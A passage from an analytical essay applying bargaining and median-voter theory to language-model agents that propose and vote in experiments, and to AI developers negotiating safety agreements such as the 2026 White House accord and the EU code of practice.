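If one worker helps cut the other to 200 hours, the orchestrator can cut the helper to 200 the following week with the other worker's vote, and the helper would lose 100 hours a week from then on. Even a one-week bonus that raised the helper's share to 800 hours would not make up for this, so both workers refuse and the division stays at 400/300/300. With smaller blocks, the future loss could be small enough for a bonus to outweigh it, so the workers would need more patience to keep refusing.

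A veto can be much more damaging when the other agents also make proposals. Nunnari's *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* studies three agents who divide a sum each round, one of whom has a veto and needs one other vote to pass a proposal. He constructs an equilibrium in which the veto holder eventually gets almost everything, whatever the starting division and however patient the agents are. This takes longer when the agents are more patient or the veto holder proposes less often. A sunset clause would stop the veto holder's gains from accumulating, because every round would start from the same default.

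### A median for each part

When a rule has several parts, a group could aim for the median on each part separately. This *issue-by-issue median* may be hard to apply if agents' preferences are private, since an agent may gain by misreporting them. Anesi (2018), in *Dynamic Legislative Policy Making under Adverse Selection*, shows that patient agents can still come close to this median in almost every round.

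In his model, each agent's preferences change over time according to known probabilities, and only that agent sees the changes. The agents send each other messages about their preferences before they propose and vote. They can't encourage honesty with payments that depend on the messages, as a group could in other settings, so they adjust later rules slightly to favour some agents and disadvantage others.

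The agents also check whether each agent sends each message as often as it should. Suppose an agent should want a strict test in about 30 percent of rounds but claims to want one in 60 percent. The others then ignore its messages for a while and replace them with random ones that have the correct frequency. An agent that makes or supports the wrong proposal gets slightly worse rules in every later round. If the agents are patient enough, this loss outweighs any immediate gain.

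To adjust payoffs this precisely, the group needs a rule with at least as many parts as the total number of possible preferences across all agents. Three agents with two possible preferences each would need at least six parts. A rule that is a single number is enough if the agents can also adjust payoffs by using a public random draw to choose between several rules. Under a mild condition on preferences, patient agents can then stay close to the current median in almost every round, even as it moves.

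Anesi proves that such an equilibrium exists, but not that agents will choose it. The same method can sustain many other ways of turning preferences into rules. It also depends on frequent opportunities to amend them. If developers revised a standard only once every few years, rewards and punishments would arrive late and count for less, so regular reviews at short intervals would work better.

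## What language-model agents do when they propose and vote

The bargaining models assume that agents vote for whatever serves them best, foresee how others will vote, and discount the future at a known rate. Researchers have begun to test these assumptions on language models, often while studying something else. None of the experiments described here had agents choose a single number through repeated proposals and votes while delay reduced their payoffs, so the results are evidence about the median theorem's assumptions but don't test its conclusion.

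### Proposals that could not pass

An agent that thinks ahead proposes its favourite among the rules that will pass. Ali (2026) tested this in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* with groups of three agents, each representing a constituency. One agent made a single final offer and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each constituency received a fallback payoff. All three agents ran on the same model and were instructed to get the best payoff for their own constituency.

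The table shows the payoffs in one game that required all three votes.

| Plan | Proposer | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan the second agent requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Remaining plan | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The proposer offered the plan that was worth 77 to its own constituency. The second agent, which stood to lose nine points, voted no, and the proposer ended up with 41. It could have got 57 by offering the remaining plan, which was better for everyone than the fallback. Under majority rule, its offer would have been the right one, because it would have needed only the third agent's vote.

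Ali first compared the two voting rules using GPT-4.1. In 12 of the games, the agents' interests conflicted, and only one of the eight plans improved on the fallback for all three agents. The proposer made an opening offer, the other two agents made counteroffers, and the proposer made a final offer. Each game had two versions of the last stage. The agents saw each other's messages in one version and only the plans in the other, which gave 24 final votes under each rule.

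Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and one constituency lost points in every one of those deals. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both made everyone better off. In six other games, where the agents' interests were aligned, the best plan passed every time under both rules.

Unanimity protected the weakest constituency. Across all 18 games, the lowest payoff was about 5 points higher than under majority rule, on a scale from 0 to 100. But in the games with a conflict, unanimity did this mostly by leaving the fallback in place. The proposers put the compromise to a vote only twice in 24 attempts, and the other agents never suggested it in their 24 counteroffers. The higher quota mainly made offers fail, whereas in theory it makes proposers offer more.

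### Counting the winners for the proposer

Ali then looked for the cause in 60 new games with Qwen3-Next-80B. All the games required unanimity and used four plans like those in the table. Before the offer, the agent that stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan publicly requested a plan. In all 60 games it asked for one that would benefit everyone.

Two copies of the proposer then played each game. Both received all the payoffs, the request, and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received the number of constituencies that would gain under each plan, which it could have worked out from the payoffs.

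| Proposer's offer | Without the count | With the count |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise that paid the proposer more | 2 | 14 |
| Compromise that the other agent requested | 4 | 17 |
| Plan that cost the other agent points | 54 | 29 |

All 37 compromise offers passed, and the agent facing a loss voted against all 83 other offers. The count therefore raised the number of mutually beneficial agreements from 6 to 31 out of 60, an increase of 41.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 18.8 to 58.5).

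These voters behaved as the theory assumes, but their task was easy. Each saw its payoff from the offer next to its fallback payoff, and there was no later round to consider. In the Baron-Ferejohn model, a voter would have to work out for itself what payoff to expect if the offer were rejected.

The proposers did much worse. The theory predicts that they will always offer the compromise that benefits them more, but they did so in only 2 of 60 games without the count and 14 with it. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have done about as well as the proposers did with the count. Proposing what the other agent requested would have produced a compromise in every game. Ali also points out that a proposer could have succeeded by picking any plan marked with a three, without thinking about votes.

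In another test, Ali gave GPT-4.1 proposers the count, repeated the number of votes needed, and told them to assume that agents vote for gains and against losses. The proposers offered the compromise in 9 of 12 conflict games under unanimity, compared with 1 of 12 under the standard instructions. The agents did not vote on these offers. It seems that the models can use a prediction about votes when the prompt supplies one, but often fail to make one themselves.

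The evidence covers two models from 2025, and stronger models may foresee votes better. Ali used only one model and one voting rule to test how the count affected actual votes. The games also had a short list of plans, known payoffs and one final offer, so they can't show whether a proposer learns from a rejection.

### Votes on a deal that seems lost

Agents find it harder to value an offer that covers several issues. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five parties negotiate the terms of a project. A deal settled five issues with four options each, so there were 1,024 possible deals. The parties took turns proposing for up to 15 rounds, and a deal needed four of the five votes. Each party had private scores for the options and a minimum total score below which it was better off without a deal.

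One of the five parties secretly wanted the talks to fail. A deal needed at least four yes votes, so if that party always voted no, the other four all had to vote yes. Every game contained a deal that met all four parties' minimums. The table shows the results for groups that had no record of earlier games.

| Model | Games with a deal | Deals in which a party accepted less than its minimum |
|---|---|---|
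| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |

A high rate of agreement can mean that agents are voting against their own interests. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning almost always reached a deal, but two thirds of its deals included a party that would have done better with no deal.

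Gemini and Grok, when reasoning, made the opposite mistake. When one of the four cooperative parties proposed a deal that met all four minimums, it passed only 9 percent of the time with Gemini and 11 percent with Grok. This was partly because two of the four had instructions to hold out for more than their minimum.

The agents' written reasoning suggests another cause. Some voted no because they expected the deal to fail anyway. One voted no after predicting that two other parties, City and Safety, would reject a deal. City then voted yes, but the group ended without a deal. The stationary models assume that agents vote as if their own vote were decisive, but these agents don't always do so.

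### Laws for a shared fishery

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents write their own laws and live under them. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each round double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and leaves the game for good if its catch and savings fall short.

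After each round's catch, the agents discuss possible rules, and each may propose a law as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group. Software first runs the law on a copy of the fishery. The agents then see a one-sentence summary and a list of immediate effects, and vote by majority. A law that passes runs every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

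Rehm ran each version of the fishery 40 times with laws and 40 times without. Each set of 40 included five runs with each of eight models. The table shows how often the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. A run counts as a success even if the group removed some of its members.

| Fishery | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough fish for five agents | 52.5% | 75.0% |
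| Barely enough fish for five agents | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few fish for five agents | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row has a *p*-value of 0.035 before correction and 0.211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons, so it is only weak evidence that self-government helps. The models also differed widely. With plenty of fish, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from no successes in five runs to four when the agents could make laws, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one.

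In the third fishery, the lake eventually yields 28 units a round. That is enough for four agents to survive, but five need 35 and can't survive without other resources. The agents often proposed laws to remove members, but rarely passed them. The next table covers all 2,171 proposals in the three fisheries.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
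| Transfers and other welfare measures | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the agent named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that might happen later, with nobody named | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Self-interest explains part of this pattern. When reasoning was off, agents in the third fishery voted for removal bills they had proposed 66 percent of the time if the ballot named only others, but 19 percent if it named them. Self-interest doesn't explain why the agents that a bill would have spared voted yes only 18 percent of the time, even though removing members would have left them more fish. But many of the bills were drastic, and 91 of the 118 in the third fishery that named someone would have removed at least two agents at once.

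Rehm also let one agent enact laws alone in the third fishery. All 32 removal laws these agents wrote took effect, but the group survived without starvation in only 15 percent of runs, compared with 2.5 percent under majority voting. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.062 before correction). All six successes came from two of the eight models.

Two changes that kept voting worked better than having a lone ruler. The success rate rose to 27.5 percent when the models used extended reasoning and, separately, when the group started with 100 units in a common treasury. The lone ruler could pass laws without votes but enacted only 3.3 per run on average, compared with 10.6 in the groups that used extended reasoning, so its poor result may partly reflect how few laws it wrote.

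### One removal law on different ballots

Rehm suspected that the ballot itself affected the votes. To test this, he took a law from an earlier run and changed when its removal clause took effect. The models then voted on each version separately, so the percentages below are shares of yes votes rather than of group decisions.

| Version of the law | Yes votes |
|---|---|
| Removes an agent now, with its name on the ballot | 8.3% |
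| Removes an agent in a later round, with nobody named | 54.7% |
| Removes an agent in a later round, with its name on the ballot | 32.6% |

If five agents voted independently at these rates, the first version would win a majority about 0.5 percent of the time and the second about 59 percent. Real groups would differ because copies of one model tend to vote alike. The share of yes votes for the second version ranged from almost none with GPT-5.4 Nano to nearly all with Claude Haiku 4.5.

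Two thirds of those who voted on the second version mentioned the removal clause in their explanations, so they had not simply missed it. When Rehm showed voters the law's program code instead of a summary, 80 percent mentioned the clause, but approval was still lower for immediate removal (4 percent) than for later removal (35 percent).

A voter that cares only about consequences could have reasons to treat these versions differently. A later removal may never happen. In the fishery runs, groups passed 66 removal laws that named nobody on the ballot, and only 24 were followed by a removal. A voter is also less likely to oppose a law if the voter doesn't know that it will be the agent removed. Naming the agent to be removed later cut approval by 39 points when that agent was the voter, but by only 5.5 points when it was another agent.

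These reasons don't explain why agents favoured delay when voting on removing someone else. An agent that knows it won't be removed should prefer an immediate removal, at least when fish are scarce, because acting sooner saves the group more fish. In the third fishery, all seven groups that first removed a member in rounds 0 to 2 survived without starvation, but only one of six that waited until round 6 or later did. These numbers are small, and the early groups may have been healthier to begin with.

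Support for removing an agent depended more on when the removal would happen than on whether the ballot named the agent. In a follow-up, Rehm tested immediate removals in which the ballot gave only the number of agents to be removed. These got 15 percent of the votes, compared with 9 percent when the ballot named the agent. Later removal with nobody named again got 55 percent.

In a separate test with 5,760 ballots, Rehm kept a different removal law fixed and added short notes to the prompt. When there were too few fish for five agents, 34 percent of agents voted for their own removal if the prompt had no note, 91 percent if it had a note about duty to the community, and 2.5 percent if it had a note about acting in one's own interest. Votes to remove another agent fell by 28 percentage points when a note described a fair procedure, including evidence and a prior warning, that the law did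 not follow. They fell by only 10 points when voters were told that the removed agent would not survive.

Bargaining theory can accommodate the notes about duty and self-interest, because an operator who writes such a note gives the agent a new objective and so in effect changes its ideal point. The effect of timing is harder to accommodate, because Black's theorem requires each agent to rank the possible rules the same way however they are presented.

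A proposal to cut the safety reserve on a shared cluster from 40 percent to 30 might fail if the cut starts today but pass if it starts next month, even if the delay makes no real difference to anyone. The median would then depend on the proposal's wording and timing as well as on the agents' objectives. Choosing the wording and timing could give a proposer power that it doesn't have in the models. Rehm tested only one law in this way, and removing a member is an unusually sensitive decision, so votes on a percentage might be steadier.

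### Judging a proposal by its proposer

In a stationary equilibrium, agents ignore who made a proposal and what that agent did before. Sarker and colleagues tested something close to this by having the same five agents play 20 different games in a row. After each game, the agents rated how much they trusted each other, and they carried only these ratings into the next game.

By the fifth game, the agents gave the saboteur their lowest trust rating in at least 82.5 percent of assessments, whichever rating method they used. Among offers that met the voter's minimum, agents accepted those from proposers they trusted 9 to 40 percentage points more often than those from proposers they distrusted. Part of this gap may be due to trusted proposers making better offers, since the comparison doesn't control for how far an offer exceeded the minimum.

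Agents that had trust ratings of the other parties but no instructions on how to use them did not reach agreement significantly more often than agents without ratings. Ratings with instructions raised Grok's rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points, from 45.5 percent without ratings to 68.5 percent, in groups where only one party had orders to bargain hard. Most of the gain came from hard bargainers voting against fewer acceptable offers. Gemini was better than Grok at identifying the saboteur with one of the three rating methods, but the instructions made no significant difference to its rate of agreement.

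Agents may also vote for others that voted for them earlier. In *NomicLaw* (2025), Asutosh Hota and Jussi Jokinen had language models propose rules for legal cases, justify them and vote. On average, agents switched their votes in 58 percent of rounds. They supported their own proposals less often in groups that mixed different models than in groups running on one model.

Groups running on one model also showed more tit-for-tat voting, and a larger share of the possible links between their agents were votes for each other's proposals (0.25 compared with 0.11). Both results would be expected if copies of a model share conventions, as the theory of repeated bargaining suggests they might. However, the single-model groups provided too little independent data for a statistical test. The rules also had no practical effect, so agents lost nothing by voting for a bad one.

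If people bargain alongside the agents, a proposer's identity could matter even more. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, found that in mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18 percent less than those labelled as human, although all the players were people.

### How patient the agents are

The median theorem needs a discount factor close to 1. One way to estimate a language model's discount factor is to work backwards from the price two agents agree on. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra played a buyer and a seller who took turns making offers, starting with the seller. Each knew what the item was worth to the other.

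Rubinstein's model predicts the price from the two discount factors. If both agents have the same δ, the seller gets this share of the gain from trade:

1/(1 + δ)

An impatient buyer accepts a high first offer because it would lose too much by waiting to make a counteroffer. As δ approaches 1, the seller's share falls toward one half.

When the agents were prompted to be patient, the seller got about 63 percent of the gain, which implies a δ of 0.59. When they were prompted that they were busy and wanted a quick deal, the seller got about 78 percent, which implies a δ of 0.28. Both values are very low. In the example with three agents at 0, 0.5 and 1, a δ of 0.59 would let the outer agents get their own ideal points passed.

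This method may not measure patience, though. The agents had no stated cost of delay, and the estimate attributes the seller's whole advantage to impatience. A buyer that gives too much weight to the first price offered would produce the same result. Deng and colleagues present the numbers as a qualitative exploration, and the model is now several generations old.

Questionnaires give the opposite impression. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) includes a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Psychologists use the answers to estimate a discount rate *k*, where a sum *A* after *D* days has a present value of

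*A*/(1 + *kD*)

The estimated discount rate, *k*, was 0.0016 for both Gemini and Claude and 0.013 for a human control group. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $95 today to the models and $72 to the people. Telling a model to answer as a heroin user multiplied its *k* by about 1.6, so this kind of patience also depends on the prompt.

Such answers may not reflect a stable attitude to time. Discounting requires that models become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rises and the delay gets shorter, but in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not follow this pattern. Some reasoning models had the same problem. As a precaution, *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests, calculates a model's implied interest rate only if its choices are consistent enough. It also gives models an interest rate to apply, which tests whether they can discount correctly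 when they know the rate.

The most direct evidence on bargaining comes from experiments in which agents are told how much they lose by delaying. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The prompts included both sides' discount factors, but only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. The agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Delay reduced their joint gain by 21 to 34 percent of the best possible total, depending on the discount factors.

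More capable models took slightly more rounds than less capable ones (3.25 compared with 2.75). They also wrote better contracts. In 19.2 percent of negotiations, the least capable models accepted a contract that lost money for one side, while the most capable models never did.

The agents responded to the stated discount factors. Among the variables the experiment changed, these accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how the two sides split the gain. Negotiations also took longer when the prompts left out discounting. But the agents still bargained longer than the stated discount factors justified, so a stated discount factor doesn't reliably predict when they will agree.

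Liang and Xu distinguish a firm's real cost of delay from the discount factor in its agent's prompt, which the firm can choose freely. Since a more patient median agent accepts a narrower range of proposals, its operator could get a better rule by telling it to act more patiently than the operator would, provided the others know its instructions. In equilibrium this causes no delay, because the first proposal passes. With real models it might cause harmful delays. Liang and Xu find that the best setting depends on the agent's role and the model.

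Agents may use almost all the time they have when there is no penalty for delay. Sarker and colleagues limited games to 15 rounds but did not penalize delay. In the setting with two hard bargainers, the groups without trust ratings that reached a deal took between 12 and 13 rounds on average. In round 8 of one game, an agent called it "way too early to settle". The agents seemed patient, but more than half of the Gemini and Grok games in that setting ended without a deal.

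However, Rehm cites work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which language-model agents used up a shared reserve much as impatient optimisers would. A model's δ therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the prompt, so a measurement from one setting may not apply in another.

### Elected planners and managers

Some researchers have agents vote on who will set the rule instead of on the rule itself. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated workers elect a planner by majority vote each tax year. Every candidate publishes its reasoning and a tax schedule before the vote, and the winner's schedule applies until the next election. The workers can compare complete proposals but can't amend them.

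Each new planner replaced the tax schedule, and total welfare rose or fell depending on how good the new schedule was. At least one agent took the median into account, since it wrote in its reasoning about "sounding fair to the median voter" while protecting its own income.

This turnover is consistent with the theory. A tax schedule has several brackets, so there is probably no core, and even well-informed voters with stable preferences could keep replacing one schedule with another. The changes could also come from inconsistent voting or from candidates misjudging what voters wanted. An election over a single flat tax rate would help distinguish these explanations, because the theory predicts that voters with stable, single-peaked preferences would settle on the median rate.

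Other designs give elected leaders less formal power or more room to bargain. Rehm describes a fishery experiment by Faulkner and colleagues in which elected leaders guide the discussion but each agent still chooses its own catch. He also cites work by Gupta and colleagues in which agents propose group norms in ordinary language. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents elect a manager by plurality every five rounds. Candidates can send voters private offers before the election, which makes side payments possible. A candidate can therefore win without proposing the median policy if its promises about something else attract enough votes.

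## Agreements among AI developers on safety rules

AI developers have begun to negotiate common safety rules, and the median theorem predicts that they will agree on the rule the middle firm wants. The theorem assumes that a vote binds every firm, that no firm can leave, and that all of them know what applies if they fail to agree. It also assumes that every firm can make proposals, that the rule can be expressed as a single number, and that the firms are about equally patient.

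Real negotiations can be far from these assumptions. On 29 September 2026, for example, President Donald Trump released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on advanced AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Each company is supposed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole system.

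### Signatures instead of votes

Each company decided for itself whether to sign the accord, which commits only its signatories. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the heads of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. A binding majority vote could have committed both companies anyway. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

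Suppose five developers, A to E, negotiate the percentage of its computing power that each must spend on safety testing. Their ideal points are again 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90, and each developer values a common rule at 100 minus the distance between the rule and its own ideal point. All five currently spend 5 percent. If a majority vote bound everyone, patient developers would settle on about 40 percent, and A and B would have to comply even though both prefer 5 percent to 40.

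A and B would refuse to sign a voluntary accord with a rule of 40 percent. If each firm compares the proposed rule with leaving everyone at 5 percent, A would sign a rule of up to 15 percent, B up to 35 percent and C up to 75 percent. The table shows the strictest rule each group of firms would sign if the others stayed at 5 percent.

| Rule | Signatories | Average spending of all five | Lowest spending by any firm |
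|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A, B, C, D, E | 15 | 15 |
| 35 | B, C, D, E | 29 | 5 |
| 75 | C, D, E | 47 | 5 |

A voluntary accord works like a unanimity rule among its signatories, because it binds only the firms that agree to it. The least willing signatory therefore limits how strict it can be. Under a true unanimity rule, a firm that refused could block the agreement, but here the others can go ahead without it. Whoever drafts the accord has to choose between a weak rule with many signatories and a strict rule with few. The strict rule may be better if the total amount of testing matters most, but a weak rule that covers everyone may be safer if one careless developer could cause a disaster.

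The limits in the table are probably too generous. They assume that a firm expects its refusal to prevent any agreement. If the others would go ahead anyway, the firm could refuse, keep its computing power for other uses and still benefit from their caution. Firm A might then refuse even a rule of 15.

### When a firm leaves

The option to leave matters even if the firms set up a body that decides by majority vote. Suppose all five join and adopt 40 percent, but A then leaves and goes back to 5 percent. The remaining ideal points are 20, 40, 70 and 90, so any number from 40 to 70 is a median. The four remaining firms may adopt a stricter rule, but it won't bind A. If they keep 40 percent, average spending across all five firms falls from 40 to 33 percent. If they move to 70 percent, the average rises to 57 percent.

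If E leaves instead, the medians range from 20 to 40. A firm that leaves because it considers the rule too weak can therefore make the rule weaker. E also has less reason to leave than A does if the rule is only a minimum, since E can stay and spend more than the rule requires. Spending more could put E at a disadvantage against its competitors, but leaving wouldn't solve that problem.

If both A and B leave, the median rises from 40 to 70, and C, D and E can end up with a rule of 70. C has no reason to leave too, because it would still rather have 70 than 5. The other firms may try to keep A and B in by offering them a weaker rule, in which case a threat to leave works like a partial veto. The median stays at 40 only if equal numbers of firms leave from both ends, such as A and E.

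### What applies without an agreement

The bargaining models also assume that everyone knows the status quo. For AI developers, what happens without a voluntary agreement may depend on a decision the government hasn't made yet. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic summary of reporting by Politico, describes two plans that the Trump administration was considering before the accord. One would create a body similar to FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg objected to it in a call with Trump in mid-August. The other plan, proposed by the investor David Sacks and supported by Elon Musk, was a more lenient, voluntary industry association.

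A developer that refuses to sign an accord might face no rule or a strict one. Suppose the five developers believe that, without an accord, the government is equally likely to impose 70 percent on all of them or leave them at 5. For A, 5 percent is worth 95 and 70 percent is worth 40, so having no accord is worth 67.5 on average. A will now sign any rule up to 42.5 percent, instead of only up to 15. D and E hope for the government's rule, so they refuse anything below 37.5. All five would sign a rule between 37.5 and 42.5, which is close to the median even though each of them has to agree.

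This depends on the firms having similar expectations. If A thinks the chance of government action is only one in five, it won't sign any rule above 26. D and E still refuse anything below 37.5, so no rule gets all five signatures. A public and believable threat of legislation could make a voluntary accord more likely than a vague threat would, because the firms would disagree less about what would happen if they refused.

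### Who wrote the accord

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg was sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, according to Stan. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives before the lunch. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) adds that Huang helped bring other companies on board. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but Semafor and Politico reported them separately.

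Zuckerberg was close to being an agenda setter, though two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Any other executive could presumably have circulated a rival draft, but would have had less than a week, between the dinner and the lunch, to gather support for it.

Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which requires terms that the least willing company would accept. But a drafter who prefers light regulation would write a similar text, and Zuckerberg had opposed the stricter of the government's plans. Readers therefore can't tell from the accord's wording whether its content came from the need for signatures or from the drafter's own preferences.

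### More than one issue, and unequal patience

Firms can disagree about a safety rule along more than one dimension. The two plans the administration considered differed in both who would check the companies and how strict the checks would be. A company might accept demanding tests if an industry association ran them, but prefer much lighter tests if a regulator did. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither names a common auditor nor specifies how to test a model, and the companies are to meet regularly to set standards. If they decide such questions as a package, majority voting would usually have no core.

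The later talks give some idea of how long a bargaining round takes. On 3 December 2026, about two months after the signing, officials met the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

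If bargaining rounds take place every two months, a firm that loses a tenth of an agreement's value per year of delay has a discount factor of about 0.98 per round. A firm that loses half the value per year, perhaps because it needs the agreement to reassure customers, has a discount factor of about 0.89. Weekly rounds would make both firms patient, but Cho and Duggan's 2009 theorem would still not cover them because their discount factors would not be similar enough.

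### A code of practice and a standards body

Developers had less control over the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Article 56 of the EU's AI Act put the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of organising the code. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts, while developers, academics and civil society groups commented on them. Developers didn't vote on the final code, which appeared in July 2025. The AI Office and representatives of the member states assessed whether it was adequate, and each developer then chose whether to sign.

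A developer that refuses to sign the code must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it complies. If the code hadn't been ready in time, the Commission could have set common rules itself. Developers therefore knew more about the alternative to an agreement than those that signed the White House accord did. Even so, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. xAI didn't have to accept or reject the whole code because developers could sign chapters separately.

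Standards bodies are closer to the bargaining models. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, has taken over protocols that AI agents use to communicate, including Google's Agent2Agent. Its template charter for technical projects gives each voting member of a steering committee one vote. The committee first looks for a consensus. If it has to vote at a meeting, a majority of those present is enough, provided at least half the members attend. Changing the charter requires the votes of two thirds of the whole committee. Individual projects can adopt other rules.

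| | White House accord | EU code of practice | Linux Foundation template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Zuckerberg, with input from Huang and officials | Independent experts | Contributors to the project |
| Who decides | Each company | Each developer, after the EU's assessment | The steering committee |
| Quota | None; each signature binds one company | None; each signature binds one developer | Majority of those present |
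| Without agreement | No accord, and an uncertain chance of regulation | The AI Act still applies | The existing version stays in force |

The committee's vote determines what the standard says, but firms can still refuse to use it. Because the software is open source, a firm that loses the vote can publish its own version. Its agents might then be unable to communicate with other firms' agents, which gives it a strong reason to accept the majority's decision. Firms don't have this incentive to follow a safety rule, since a model that fails to meet it can still work well with other companies' products. A majority vote that works for a protocol may therefore not work for a safety requirement.

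### What models of AI races assume

Economists and computer scientists have formally modeled safety and competition among AI developers, but their models mostly leave out the kind of bargaining this theory describes. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to maximum speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm chooses its own speed and can respond to what the other does, but the firms don't make proposals or vote.

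Suppose two AI firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race, and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety research. If getting ahead of safety brings a constant risk of disaster, both firms prefer pacing to racing when that risk is above 5 percent a year. But either firm might try to pull ahead, because its profits rise with its own capabilities and fall with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study when the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

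In that middle range, a voluntary accord might help even without enforcement. If each firm would pace as long as it expected the other to, a public commitment could give both firms that expectation. The commitment would be less useful if firms could hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm's new capabilities stay secret until it deploys them, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Patience also helps, because a lower discount rate makes pacing an equilibrium in more cases, but in this model it affects whether the firms cooperate, not which of several rules they adopt.

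*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) includes bargaining, but only over revenue. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety. A company that makes a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use then agree on how to split the revenue. The general-purpose company invests in safety first, and the specialist can add to that investment.

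In Laufer and colleagues' model, requiring a minimum level of safety can reduce safety. Suppose a product earns 2 for each unit of safety, a general-purpose company and a specialist split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product reaches 1. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.9. If the general-purpose company adds nothing, the specialist has to add all 0.9, and it still makes a small profit. The general-purpose company's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.9, so it stops investing, and safety falls from 1 to 0.9. Laufer and colleagues find that a suitable minimum for both companies can avoid this problem. An accord among developers has a similar weakness if it binds only some of the firms whose work affects safety.

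*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) addresses how to get AI companies to participate voluntarily. It proposes an independent matchmaker that helps them share computing power and data, charges them a fee for each deal, and spends the money on safety research. Suppose a deal is worth 100 to two companies together, arranging it themselves would cost them 60, and the matchmaker charges 40. Each company gets 30 by using the matchmaker and 20 without it, so both choose to take part.

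Once the two companies have met, they could avoid the matchmaker's fee by making their next deal in private. The matchmaker can deter this by threatening to exclude them from later deals. If one deal comes up in each period, the threat works in this example as long as the companies' discount factor is above 0.4. Kapelko's model therefore includes a benefit that a company loses when it leaves, which the White House accord seems to lack. But the model assumes an equal split of the gains, and a formula sets the fee according to the expected harm from faster development, so the companies don't bargain over either.

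Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the companies in a race. In each round, the players simultaneously choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development is 50 percent faster and earns more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds, and the player in front at the end gets a prize of 100, which tied players share. A winner risks losing everything, and the risk rises with the proportion of rounds in which it chose unsafe development.

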